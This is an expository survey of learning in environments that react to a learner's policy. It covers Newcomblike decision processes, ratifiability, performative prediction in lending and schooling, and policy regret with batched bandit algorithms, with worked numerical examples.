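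The casino differs from Newcomb's problem because its machines respond to the causes of the gambler's inclination, not to what she finally does, so she can switch without changing the payouts. If Newcomb's predictor saw only an initial inclination that the player could override, the criterion would recommend taking both boxes, since this adds $1,000 whichever inclination she has.

Now suppose the casino could forecast the gambler's final choice and always gave that machine the lower of the two payouts in its row. She would then win only 15 per cent of the time, whether she always followed her inclination or always went against it. The other machine would have paid 0.45 on average, so her regret would be 0.30 per round either way, and she could not reduce it by using a record of her inclinations.

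## Where learners that value actions settle, and what changes if they value policies

When an environment responds to a learner's policy, accurate estimates of each action's reward can still lead the learner to a poor policy. Garrabrant's agent, for example, got about a tenth of the reward it could have had. Bell and colleagues study where such learners end up in general, using a model called a Newcomblike decision process.

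In this model, a learner in state s draws an action a from its policy π, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward. Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the new state and the reward depend directly on the policy as well as on s, a and chance:

new state = T(s, a, π)

reward = R(s, a, s′, π).

The examples below have only one state, so the average reward of an action can be written R(a, π).

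R has a value even for actions that π never takes. The model therefore defines the reward another action would have given if the policy had stayed the same and only the action had changed. External regret makes the same comparison.

In this model, the environment may respond to the policy in any way, whereas in a game the other players respond rationally. Drivers who share the road with self-driving cars probably don't reason rationally about rare crashes, and they have only a rough idea of how the cars behave. Bell and colleagues also give the example of recommendation systems. A user may skip a cat video because she fears that her recommendations will soon be full of them, so the success of one recommendation depends on how the system recommends in general.

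Most of their results are about continuous processes, in which a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only a little. A continuous process always has a best policy, but a discontinuous one may not. Suppose the learner takes one action with probability p, and that action gives a reward of p when p is below 1 but 0 when p equals 1. The other action always gives 0. For any p below 1, the learner can do better by raising p slightly while keeping it below 1.

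### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

The learners that Bell and colleagues study keep an estimate Q(a) of what each action pays. With a single state, the standard rule called Q-learning moves the estimate for the chosen action a little towards the latest reward r,

Q(a) ← (1 − α)·Q(a) + α·r,

where α is the learning rate, and leaves the other estimates unchanged. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another one. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). At a high temperature τ it chooses almost evenly, and at a temperature near zero it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Designers usually lower ε or τ over time, so that the learner explores a lot at first and becomes greedy later.

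Suppose the policy of such a learner converges to π. Each action's average reward then converges to R(a, π), and so does the learner's estimate of it if the learner never stops trying every action. If π gave some probability to an action with a lower average reward than another, the learner's estimate for that action would eventually be lower too. The action's probability would then fall to zero as the learner became greedy, moving the policy away from π. So the learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only actions that are best when the learner follows it. Bell and colleagues prove this for every learner that becomes greedy and whose estimates become accurate if its policy converges. This includes learners that approximate their estimates with a neural network, provided the approximation becomes accurate.

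A ratifiable policy is the same thing as a policy that has zero regret while the learner follows it. The regret per round at π is

regret(π) = maxₐ R(a, π) − Σₐ π(a)·R(a, π).

The sum is a weighted average of the actions' rewards, so it equals the maximum only if every action with positive weight has the maximum reward. This means regret is zero exactly when π takes only best actions. A learner that values actions and converges therefore ends up with zero regret, although its update rule never calculates regret.

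Three of Bell and colleagues' examples show how differently this can turn out.

| Problem | Ratifiable policies | Expected reward | Best policy | Expected reward | Regret of best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two boxes | 5 | Always one box | 10 | 5 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city with probability 1/2 | 5 | The same | 5 | 0 |
| Coordination Game | Always a | 2 | Always a | 2 | 0 |
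| | Always b | 1 | | | |
| | a with probability 1/3 | 0.67 | | | |

In this version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 5 more on average than taking one, whatever the agent's policy. Any policy that sometimes takes one box therefore includes an inferior action, so a learner that values actions can settle only on always taking both. It then gets 5 per round, when always taking one box would have paid 10.

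In Death in Damascus, a man will die tomorrow if he is in the same city as Death. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting the man's policy, and in this version chooses each city with the same probability as the man does. The man's reward is 10 if he survives and 0 if he dies. If he stays with probability d, his expected reward is 10·(1 − d) in Damascus and 10·d in Aleppo. These are equal only at d = 1/2, which is also where his overall expected reward, 20·d·(1 − d), is highest.

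Low regret is a good aim in this problem. The average rewards of the two cities add up to 10 in every round, so over any period at least one city averages 5 or more. A no-regret learner therefore earns at least 5 per round in the long run, and no policy earns more than 5.

In the Coordination Game, the learner plays against an opponent who draws actions from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both play a, 1 if both play b, and nothing if they differ. If the learner plays a with probability p, the expected reward is 2p for action a and 1 − p for action b. When p is above 1/3, a has the higher expected reward, and the learner moves towards always playing a. When p is below 1/3, b does, and the learner moves towards always playing b. A learner that starts at p = 0.3 may therefore end up with half the reward of one that starts at 0.4, though neither will have any regret.

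If a learner eventually stops exploring, its estimates for the actions it no longer takes may stay wrong. It can then settle on any policy whose chosen actions all pay the same, and every deterministic policy meets this condition because it chooses only one action. A learner that one-boxes from the start and never tries both boxes can go on earning 10. But even this weaker condition can rule out the best policy. Bell and colleagues give an example in which the actions pay

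R(1) = 1 − 100·(p − 1/2)²

R(2) = −100·(p − 1/2)²,

where p is the probability of action 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.50. But action 1 pays exactly 1 more than action 2 at every p, so no learner of this kind can settle there. The only ratifiable policy always takes action 1, which earns −24.

### Learners that never settle

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy. The proof maps each policy π to the set of policies that would be best if the rewards stayed as they are under π. A policy is ratifiable exactly when it belongs to its own set, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. Ratifiable policies resemble equilibria in game theory. When a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, as in the Coordination Game, its policy is ratifiable exactly when the two players are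 in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by switching alone.

A learner may not find a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An ε-greedy learner can't settle in Death in Damascus, because it always strongly favours one city and the only ratifiable policy favours neither. While it favours Damascus, Death is usually there, so Aleppo begins to look better. Once it favours Aleppo, Death goes there too. With ε = 0.01 the learner earns about 0.2 per round, although it could earn 5 by tossing a coin. Over a long run it may well visit the two cities equally often, as a coin-tosser would, but its choice in each round is almost certain.

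Softmax learners can mix their actions more evenly. Bell and colleagues tested them on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0 if Death is there. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability q, the cities pay

Aleppo: 5q + 10·(1 − q) = 10 − 5q

Damascus: 10q.

These are equal at q = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an expected reward of about 6.67. Bell and colleagues made the problem asymmetric because a softmax learner at a high temperature chooses evenly anyway, so in the original problem it is hard to tell whether the learner has learned anything.

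Bell and colleagues set the temperature in round n to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling, and simulated 20,000 runs for each value of α in steps of 0.025. They counted a run as successful if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, compared with about 5 for a learner that always went to Aleppo. With slow enough cooling, the learners reliably found the mixed policy. The success rate has a kink at α = 0.5, which they examined by running 510,000 simulations for each of several values between 0.5 and 0.55. They concluded that the kink is real but did not explain it.

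In some problems, even slow cooling does not help. The Repellor Problem has three actions, and its only ratifiable policy takes each of them a third of the time. Each action gives a higher reward when the next one in a cycle is likely. When all three probabilities are nearly equal, each action also gives a bonus that increases with its own probability, so a learner close to the even mixture tends to move away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that a slowly cooling softmax learner will almost surely never settle on any policy in this problem.

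Their other example, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, is less artificial. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In simulations, both softmax and ε-greedy learners cycled through the moves. While a learner mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper looks best. Switching to paper makes scissors look best, and switching to scissors makes rock look best. For the ε-greedy learners, each cycle took longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners never converge in this game.

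Failing to settle does little harm in this game. The ratifiable policy, which has no regret, plays each move a third of the time and earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 per round. Always playing rock draws every round and earns 0, the most any policy can get, but it has a regret of 1 because paper would have won. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 keeps changing which move it favours, but it is always close to playing a single move, so it earns about −0.09 per round. That is far more than it would earn by settling on the ratifiable policy.

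Even if the policy never settles, the share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may settle. Bell and colleagues show that, for a learner whose exploration dies out, any actions that keep a positive share must give equal rewards when the learner takes each of them with certainty. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0, so an ε-greedy learner cannot keep visiting both in fixed shares. If its shares settle at all, it must be going to Aleppo nearly every time. It then earns about 5, compared with 6.67 for a softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly. Learners that use the same estimates can therefore earn different rewards, depending on how they turn the estimates into choices.

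### Is it irrational to make a choice that one will regret?

Philosophers discussed ratifiability long before anyone applied it to learning algorithms. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) explains that Richard Jeffrey introduced it in the second edition of a book on evidential decision theory, as a kind of equilibrium for a single agent. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who has finally decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because a player who has decided on one box is confident that the million is there and would rather take both.

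Jeffrey hoped that evidential decision theory could in this way give the same advice as causal decision theory, without relying on the concept of a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded that the two sometimes disagree, and Joyce argued that the reasons for adopting the test are causal anyway.

Jeffrey, in *Decision*, a later text, suggests instead that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem at all. If the description gives the reliability of the prediction in both directions, it already determines how likely the agent is to make each choice:

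P(one box)/P(two boxes) = [P(one box | full)·P(full | two boxes)] / [P(two boxes | full)·P(full | one box)].

For example, suppose the box is full with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, and that 90 per cent of the agents with a full box take only that box. The ratio is then (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1, so she must think she is equally likely to make either choice. As long as these numbers stay fixed, she can't make up her mind. Jeffrey argues that in a normal decision, the probabilities of the acts change while the probabilities of the states given the acts stay fixed. A Newcomblike decision process avoids this difficulty because it specifies only how the rewards depend on the policy, and the learner can still change its policy.

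The intuitive case for ratifiability is that a rational person should not make decisions she can foresee regretting. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) argues that standard evidential decision theory violates this principle. Ratifiability also helps with Andy Egan's example of an assassin who knows that pulling the trigger is evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. Before he decides, he may think the lesion unlikely and expect a good shot, but once he has decided to shoot, he should expect to miss. A causal decision theorist who considers only the assassin's beliefs before he decides may tell him to shoot, whereas the ratifiability test also takes into account the evidence that his decision provides.

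However, sometimes every choice leads to regret. Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, starts from the principle that a decision is irrational if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret it. This principle supports two-boxing. But suppose a player may take only one of two opaque boxes, A and B. A predictor has put $1,000 in the box he thinks she will not take. If he is right 60 per cent of the time, then as soon as she has decided on A, she should value A at $400 and B at $600, and the reverse if she has decided on B. She will regret either decision before opening the box. Pruss notes that the case is not far-fetched, since a friend might well guess such choices with better than even odds.

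Pruss doubts that both choices are irrational, and is inclined to treat the case as a counterexample. He tentatively suggests a weaker principle, that learning one has made a decision *rationally* never requires one to regret it. This leaves open that taking A is neither rational nor irrational. In Newcomb's problem, the weaker principle implies only that one-boxing isn't rational, so unlike the original it doesn't show that two-boxing is rational.

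Others think a rational agent in such cases will end up undecided. According to the Encyclopedia, both Arntzenius and Joyce hold that deliberation can end in a probability distribution over the options instead of a single choice, and that the agent may regret whichever option she takes. They disagree about whether this regret makes the option less rational, as Arntzenius believes it does. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's remedy relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

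Ratifiability can also come in degrees. With two options, A's degree of ratifiability is A's value minus B's value, both given that one takes A. Gallow and David Barnett propose choosing the option with the higher degree. This degree is Chloe's measure of loss from Gallow's dialogue with the sign reversed, so their rule also favours the envelope with the lower average return.

These arguments are about a single act, and the case for ratifiability is weaker for a policy. A learner that always takes one box against a predictor who reads its policy may regret every draw, but it has no reason to regret the policy. Ratifiability also doesn't help a learner choose well in the Coordination Game, since a policy that earns 0.67 and one that earns 2 both pass the test.

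### Learning what whole policies pay

The learner can instead estimate the reward from each policy rather than from each action. It treats each policy as an arm of a bandit problem, follows that policy for a while and averages the rewards. Because the environment responds to the policy, these averages already include the effect of the prediction.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, policies that take one box with probability 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 have expected rewards of 5, 6.25, 7.5, 8.75 and 10. A learner that tries all five and then favours the one with the highest average reward will end up always taking one box. It doesn't need to estimate what two boxes would have earned in a round in which it took one. Its regret compared with the best of the five policies is also meaningful again, because it could have earned 10 in every round by using that policy.

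In an early model of this kind from economics, *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) match players at random with predictors who can observe the players' types. One type accounts for its own predictability when calculating expected utility and so takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. Evolution favours the one-boxers. Albert and Heiner stress that this requires no unusual assumptions about causation, because a player's type exists before the prediction and can therefore influence what the predictor does.

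Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, similarly shows that an agent ends up acting as evidential decision theory recommends if it learns by what psychologists call the law of effect, doing whatever has brought high rewards in similar situations before. An agent can learn this way even though nobody can observe counterfactuals or directly test which decision theory has them right.

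Crediting rewards to actions is enough if the predictor forecasts actions, but it leads to two-boxing if the predictor reads the learner's policy. In that case, the learner has to credit rewards to policies instead. As Bell and colleagues describe this line of work, the learner assigns values to whatever it really chooses, and comes to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those it considers.

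This remedy works only if the predictor responds to the policy that the learner is currently following. Suppose a learner uses Exp3 to choose between the policies "always one box" and "always both boxes", and draws one of them in each round. If the predictor reads Exp3's probabilities before the draw, the learner is effectively the same as before, because the probability of drawing "always one box" is the probability of taking one box. It again drifts towards two-boxing. For the averages to include a policy's effect on the prediction, the learner must fix the policy before the predictor examines it. An environment that learns from experience may also take some time to respond to a change of policy.

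The method also needs a lot of data. With two actions in each of ten states, a learner that values actions has 20 numbers to estimate, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies, and infinitely many that randomise. The regret bound for Exp3 gives a rough idea of how much data is needed. The bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 960 rounds with two options, but takes about 4.9 million rounds with 1,024. Each of those rounds is a full trial of a policy, which may involve many actions.

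Similar policies often earn similar rewards, and a learner can use this to save data. In a continuous process, a coarse grid of policies may come close to the best one. In the example where the best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.505, trying 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5, and the maximum is 0.5025. Bell and colleagues mention the more general method of training a function to predict any policy's expected reward from a description of the policy. In principle this would avoid the failures they found, but they note that it has not been shown to be practical. They expect realistic learners for such problems to extend methods that value actions, because these methods are well developed and most real environments respond only partly to the policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies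 more directly.

### Models that change the people they predict

Machine learning researchers met the same problem in another form. A bank's model of credit risk affects which information applicants report and what loans they get, which changes the data the bank will use to train its next model. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced a general framework for this in 2020, called performative prediction. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, a model trained on today's data is probably no longer the best one once its deployment has changed the data. Retraining changes the data again, and so on.

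Let V(θ, θ′) be the expected reward of a model with parameters θ on the data that arise when the bank deploys a model with parameters θ′. The framework has two standards for a good model:

- A model θ is performatively stable if V(θ, θ) ≥ V(θ′, θ) for every θ′. No other model does better on the data that θ produces, so retraining gives back the same model.
- A model θ is performatively optimal if V(θ, θ) ≥ V(θ′, θ′) for every θ′. No other model does better on the data that it would itself produce.

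If we treat the deployed model as the policy, stability corresponds to ratifiability, and optimality corresponds to choosing the policy with the highest expected reward. An optimal model always does at least as well as a stable one, but neither property implies the other.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) uses a loan example in which the probability of repayment is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where X describes the applicant, μ is a baseline effect and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Suppose X is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the other half, μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.4. The model predicts a repayment probability of 1/2 + θX, and its reward is 1 minus the squared error of the prediction. Applicants it scores poorly repay less often than they otherwise would, perhaps because the bank charges them more interest.

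Each time the bank retrains on the resulting data, it sets the new θ to 0.1 plus 0.4 times the old θ. If θ starts at 0.5, it moves to 0.3, then 0.22, then 0.188, and approaches 1/6. Performative regret, in the last column, is the reward the optimal model would get on the data produced by deploying it, minus the reward the learner received.

| θ | Repayment if X = +1 | Reward | Best reward on the same data | External regret | Performative regret |
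|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (optimal) | 80% | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 72% | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 1/6 (stable) | 67% | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.022 |

Each time the bank retrains, it picks the best model for its current data, and its reward falls. The optimal model has an external regret of 0.040, because a more cautious model would have predicted the same applicants better. But using that model would also have changed how those applicants behaved.

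The optimal model is best only for the bank's accuracy, which it achieves partly by making people more predictable. Under the optimal model, only 20 per cent of applicants with X = −1 repay their loans, compared with 33 per cent under the stable model. Whether moving from the stable model to the optimal one is an improvement depends on effects that the reward doesn't include.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining converges to a stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak and smooth, and the loss function curves strongly enough around its minimum. In the loan example the influence is weak enough, since a change in θ changes the next θ by only 0.4 times as much. But influence is often not smooth. For example, schools may offer extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*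 (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin in which students' actual chances of graduating jump at the cutoff.

With jumps like this, there may be no stable model. In an example that Farina and Perdomo take from the 2020 paper, a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining produces the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, with a squared error of 1 every time. If the reward is again 1 minus the squared error, the learner gets 0 in every round, although always predicting 1/2 would earn 0.75. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally intractable.

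Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the learner choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that if a learner has external regret Regret(T) after T rounds, picking one of its T models at random falls short of perfect stability by at most Regret(T)/T. The theorem requires no assumption about how people respond to predictions. The proof is short because external regret and stability both compare the models used with another model on the same data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for finding such mixtures with fewer deployments.

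In the example with the jump, a no-regret algorithm such as gradient descent takes small steps towards the latest outcome and ends up hovering around 1/2. It earns nearly 0.75 there, so the stable mixture is also nearly optimal. In the loan example, the only stable mixture is the single model with θ = 1/6. Every no-regret algorithm therefore ends up with an average reward of 0.778, compared with 0.800 for the optimal model. Farina and Perdomo think their theorem explains why common training methods don't lead to runaway feedback. That stability is valuable for a bank or a school, but the stable outcome can still be a poor one.

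To find the optimal model, a learner has to discover how people would respond to models it has not yet deployed. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists several approaches, including bandit methods such as that of Jagadeesan and colleagues in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022). The problem is easier in one respect than an ordinary bandit problem, because the learner sees a whole dataset after each deployment instead of a single reward, and can calculate how any other model would have scored on that data. But it can't see what data another model would have produced.

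Knowing the form of the response helps a great deal. If the bank knows that repayment depends linearly on θ, it needs only two deployments and enough applicants. It will see that 60 per cent of applicants with X = +1 repay at θ = 0 and 70 per cent at θ = 0.25, so it can work out the response to every other model and go directly to θ = 0.5. If the relationship isn't linear, the bank may choose a poor model, and only a further deployment will reveal the mistake.

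These trials affect real people, so *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (2023) argues that regret should reflect everyone who encounters an imperfect model during the search, not only the final model's quality. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of people, the deployed models must also approach the optimal one. Policy regret makes a similar comparison for environments that react to a learner's past actions.

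In practice, the data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) describes each round's data as a combination of people's response to the model and an outside change. A weight between 0 and 1 sets their relative strength and may vary over time. If repayments fall after a bank deploys a new model, the cause could be the model or a recession. The best model may then differ from month to month, so the learner can no longer simply aim to converge to one stable or optimal model.

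## Policy regret: counting how the environment would have reacted

A bank's new model changes the data the bank will see later, and a learner's action can likewise change its later rewards. External regret leaves out these effects because its counterfactual changes only the current move.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that an algorithm can therefore lower its regret either by getting more reward or by reducing the reward that the alternatives seem to give. Suppose that after a certain action, the environment gives no reward for any choice in the next round. They write that an algorithm repeating this action forever "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". It gets no reward from the second round on, but its regret stops growing because every alternative also gets no reward in those rounds.

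Policy regret is their remedy:

Policy regret(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

In the first term, every action in the history is now a, so the environment responds to a learner that really plays a throughout. In an oblivious environment the history makes no difference, so policy regret equals external regret.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari mention two earlier attempts to deal with environments that react. In 2002, Neri Merhav and colleagues gave an algorithm with low policy regret under full feedback, though they did not spell out what was wrong with the usual definition of regret. In 2006, Daniela Pucci de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo analysed their algorithms without using regret. They assumed that a learner can discover the true value of a fixed action at any time by repeating it for long enough.

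### A predictor who copies the last choice

Suppose a player faces Newcomb's problem every day. The opaque box contains 10 when it is full, and the transparent box always contains 1. The predictor predicts that the player will do what she did the day before, and he fills the opaque box on the first day.

On any given day, taking both boxes pays 1 more than taking one. The player's external regret is therefore 1 for each day on which she takes one box. But each such day also fills the box for the next. If she takes one box on a share f of the days, then over a long run she gets

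- a reward of 10f + (1 − f) = 1 + 9f per day
- an external regret of f per day
- a policy regret of 10 − (1 + 9f) = 9(1 − f) per day.

| Player | Reward per day | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternates | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Always both boxes | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Every reduction of 0.1 in external regret adds 0.9 to policy regret, so no player can keep both low. A no-regret learner ends up taking both boxes almost every day and earning about 1. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty almost every day, so one-boxing seems to pay nothing.

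One-boxers and two-boxers have no reason to disagree about this problem. Today's choice causes tomorrow's prediction. A causal decision theorist who wants the highest total will therefore also take one box every day except the last, when taking both adds 1 and has no further effects.

### When the first move decides everything

No learner can guarantee low policy regret in every adaptive environment. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with a short example. Any learner chooses some action A in round 1 with a probability q above zero. The environment gives a reward of 1 for every action in round 1. From round 2 on, it gives 0 for every action if the learner began with A, and 1 for every action otherwise.

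Taking some other action throughout would earn 1 per round. The learner starts with A with probability q and then misses out on 1 in every later round, so its expected policy regret is at least q·(T − 1). If there are only two actions, the learner starts with one of them with probability at least 1/2, and the environment can give that action the role of A. The learner then loses at least half of the available reward on average. Its external regret is still zero, because all actions pay the same in any round.

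A predictor who judges a player by her first choice and never changes his mind would create much the same problem. Nothing warns the player before that choice, so her high policy regret reflects bad luck rather than bad learning. The example also violates de Farias and Megiddo's assumption, because repeating a good action after a bad start does not reveal its value.

Other environments defeat one particular algorithm. In an example by Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the environment runs a copy of Exp3 on the learner's actions and rewards so far. The reward for action a is then 1 − p(a), where p(a) is the probability that the copy would take a next. The example uses a version of Exp3 that counts losses, so an action loses weight whenever its reward is less than 1.

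If the learner is Exp3, its more likely action always gives the lower reward. With two actions, its probabilities therefore settle at one half each, and its average reward is 1/2 per round. If someone always took action A instead, the copy would lower A's weight in every round until p(A) was almost zero, and A's reward would then be almost 1. Exp3's policy regret is therefore about 1/2 per round, while its external regret is close to zero.

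### Playing in batches

In both examples the environment remembers the learner's whole past. The problem becomes manageable if the reward in round t depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari call such an environment m-memory-bounded. An oblivious environment has m = 0, and the predictor that copies the last choice has m = 1.

For these environments, they turn any bandit algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret. The new learner divides the rounds into batches of τ. At the start of each batch, it gets an action from the original algorithm and repeats it until the batch ends. It then passes the batch's average reward to the algorithm as the reward for a single round.

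The copying predictor shows why this works. With batches of ten days, the average rewards are:

| Choice in the previous batch | One box in this batch | Both boxes in this batch |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | 2 |
| Both boxes | 9 | 1 |

A player who switches to both boxes gets 11 on the first day and 1 on each of the other nine, an average of 2. One-boxing is now better by 8 in both rows, although it is worse by 1 on any single day. Exp3 therefore learns to take one box. Even batches of two days would be enough, because one-boxing would still be better by 4.

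For rewards between 0 and 1, the general bound is the sum of three possible losses. Let R(J) be the largest external regret the original algorithm can have after J rounds, and let τ be larger than m.

- **Choosing between batches.** The algorithm plays about T/τ batches, and each one stands for τ real rounds. Its regret therefore contributes at most τ·R(T/τ).
- **The start of each batch.** External regret imagines a switch to action a in the current batch only. Once the learner has taken a for m rounds, the environment remembers nothing else and pays what it would have paid had the learner taken a all along. Only the first m rounds of a batch can differ, by at most 1 each, which contributes at most m·T/τ.
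- **Rounds left over at the end.** There are fewer than τ of these.

So the policy regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + m·T/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the middle term but increase the first, because the algorithm gets fewer observations. For Exp3, R(J) is of order √J, so the first term is of order √(Tτ). The best compromise is a τ of order T^(1/3), which makes both terms of order T^(2/3). In general, batching turns external regret of order T^q into policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)).

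Suppose there are two actions, a million rounds and a memory of one. Batches of about 74 rounds give the lowest bound on policy regret, about 40,000, or 0.04 per round. Exp3's bound on external regret is about 3,100 in total. With a thousand times as many rounds, the bound on policy regret would fall to 0.004 per round.

The learner doesn't have to know m, as long as its batches are longer than m. If it does know m, it can leave the first m rewards of each batch out of the average. The rewards the original algorithm receives then don't depend on earlier batches, so a guarantee for oblivious environments is enough. The method also works against a stronger benchmark that can change its action up to s times, which adds at most s batches' worth of regret.

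### Why policy regret falls more slowly

Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether a better algorithm could improve on T^(2/3). In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors under bandit feedback. In their environment the rewards are fixed in advance, but the learner incurs a cost of 1 each time it changes its action, and so no cost if it always takes the same one. Because this cost depends on the previous action, the environment has a memory of one round.

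The rewards of all the actions drift randomly together over time, but one action's reward is always higher than the others' by a small amount ε. The learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. If that reward rises, the learner can't tell whether it has found the better action or all the rewards have risen. It learns about which action is better only by comparing rewards before and after it switches actions.

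Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs about 1/ε² switches to detect a difference of ε. With a million rounds and ε = 0.01, it can make about 10,000 switches, which add about 10,000 to its loss. Or it can leave the difference undetected and lose 0.01 in a large share of the rounds, which also adds a loss of the order of 10,000. In general, over T rounds, setting ε to T^(−1/3) makes both losses of order T^(2/3).

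The difficult part of the proof is choosing how the shared reward changes over time. If it changed independently in every round, the learner could average its rewards over one long run of each action, switching only once. If it followed an ordinary random walk, it would drift out of the range from 0 to 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had allowed such drift in an earlier version of the result.

Dekel and colleagues instead calculate the shared reward in round t by adding fresh noise to its value in an earlier round, which they find by writing t in binary and changing the last 1 to 0. Round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000), for example. In a million rounds, each value is the sum of at most 20 noise terms, so the reward stays within range. Each switch also gives the learner information about at most 20 rounds.

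With full feedback, switching costs alone allow a regret of order √T, because the learner can compare the actions without switching. But Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, show that another environment with a memory of one forces a policy regret of at least T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T) even with full feedback. They delay the wandering reward by a round, so that each round's reward depends on the previous action. The learner sees what every action would earn in the current round given the previous action it actually took, but not what it would have earned had that previous action been different. The rate that Merhav and colleagues achieved with full feedback in 2002 was therefore already close to the best possible.

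These lower bounds rely on rewards that can change in any way over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues find that if each action's rewards instead follow a fixed distribution, a learner with bandit feedback needs only about log log T switches, and its regret is again close to order √T.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict and when they agree

The copying predictor makes it impossible to keep both kinds of regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that such conflicts also occur in environments with a longer memory. In their example, the learner chooses between A and B. If its last two actions were both A, A gives a reward of 1/2 and B gives a reward of 1. After any other pair of actions, both give a reward of 0.

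Always taking A earns 1/2 per round, which is the most any learner can get in the long run. Its policy regret is zero, but its external regret is 1/2 per round, because B would have given 1 every time. To avoid external regret, the learner must take B nearly every time B would give 1, and each time the next two rounds give no reward. The best it can do is repeat A, A, B, which earns 1/3 per round and leaves a policy regret of 1/6 per round.

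The proof wrongly concludes that a learner with no external regret must earn almost nothing. The pattern A, A, B is a counterexample, but the theorem still holds because the pattern's total policy regret, at 1/6 per round, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The main text also describes a symmetrical version, in which two Bs in a row work as well as two As. In that version the two kinds of regret don't conflict, because the pattern A, A, B, B earns 1/2 per round with neither. The theorem therefore depends on the asymmetrical version in the appendix.

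Arora, Dinitz and colleagues consider such environments artificial and turn to repeated games, in which the opponent pursues its own reward. They show that low external regret implies low policy regret if both players use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last m moves hardly changes the algorithm's current probabilities. A stable opponent therefore hardly reacts to recent moves, so counting its reactions makes little difference to the regret. Exp3 and multiplicative weights are stable. In a game of a million rounds, for example, changing the last ten moves shifts the probabilities of multiplicative weights by at most about 0.01 in total.

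This agreement depends on a narrower definition of policy regret, under which the player would have taken the fixed action only in the last m rounds. That can leave out slower reactions, as in the Coordination Game, where agreeing on a pays both players twice as much as agreeing on b. If both players use multiplicative weights and start by playing b most of the time, they settle on b. If one of them had played a for the last ten rounds, the other would still have played b, so neither has any regret under this definition. But if one had played a from the beginning, the other would have learned to play a as well, and both would now earn twice as much.

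Low policy regret also leads to a new kind of equilibrium, called a policy equilibrium. When all players have low external regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action while the others carried on as before. In a policy equilibrium, no player would gain by switching to a fixed action once the others had reacted. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues include these reactions by defining the equilibrium as a probability distribution over rules that map the opponent's recent moves to a player's next move. They prove that players with low policy regret approach the set of such equilibria, and that every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to one.

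The reverse is not true, as a small game shows. The row player chooses a or b, and the column player chooses c or d:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |

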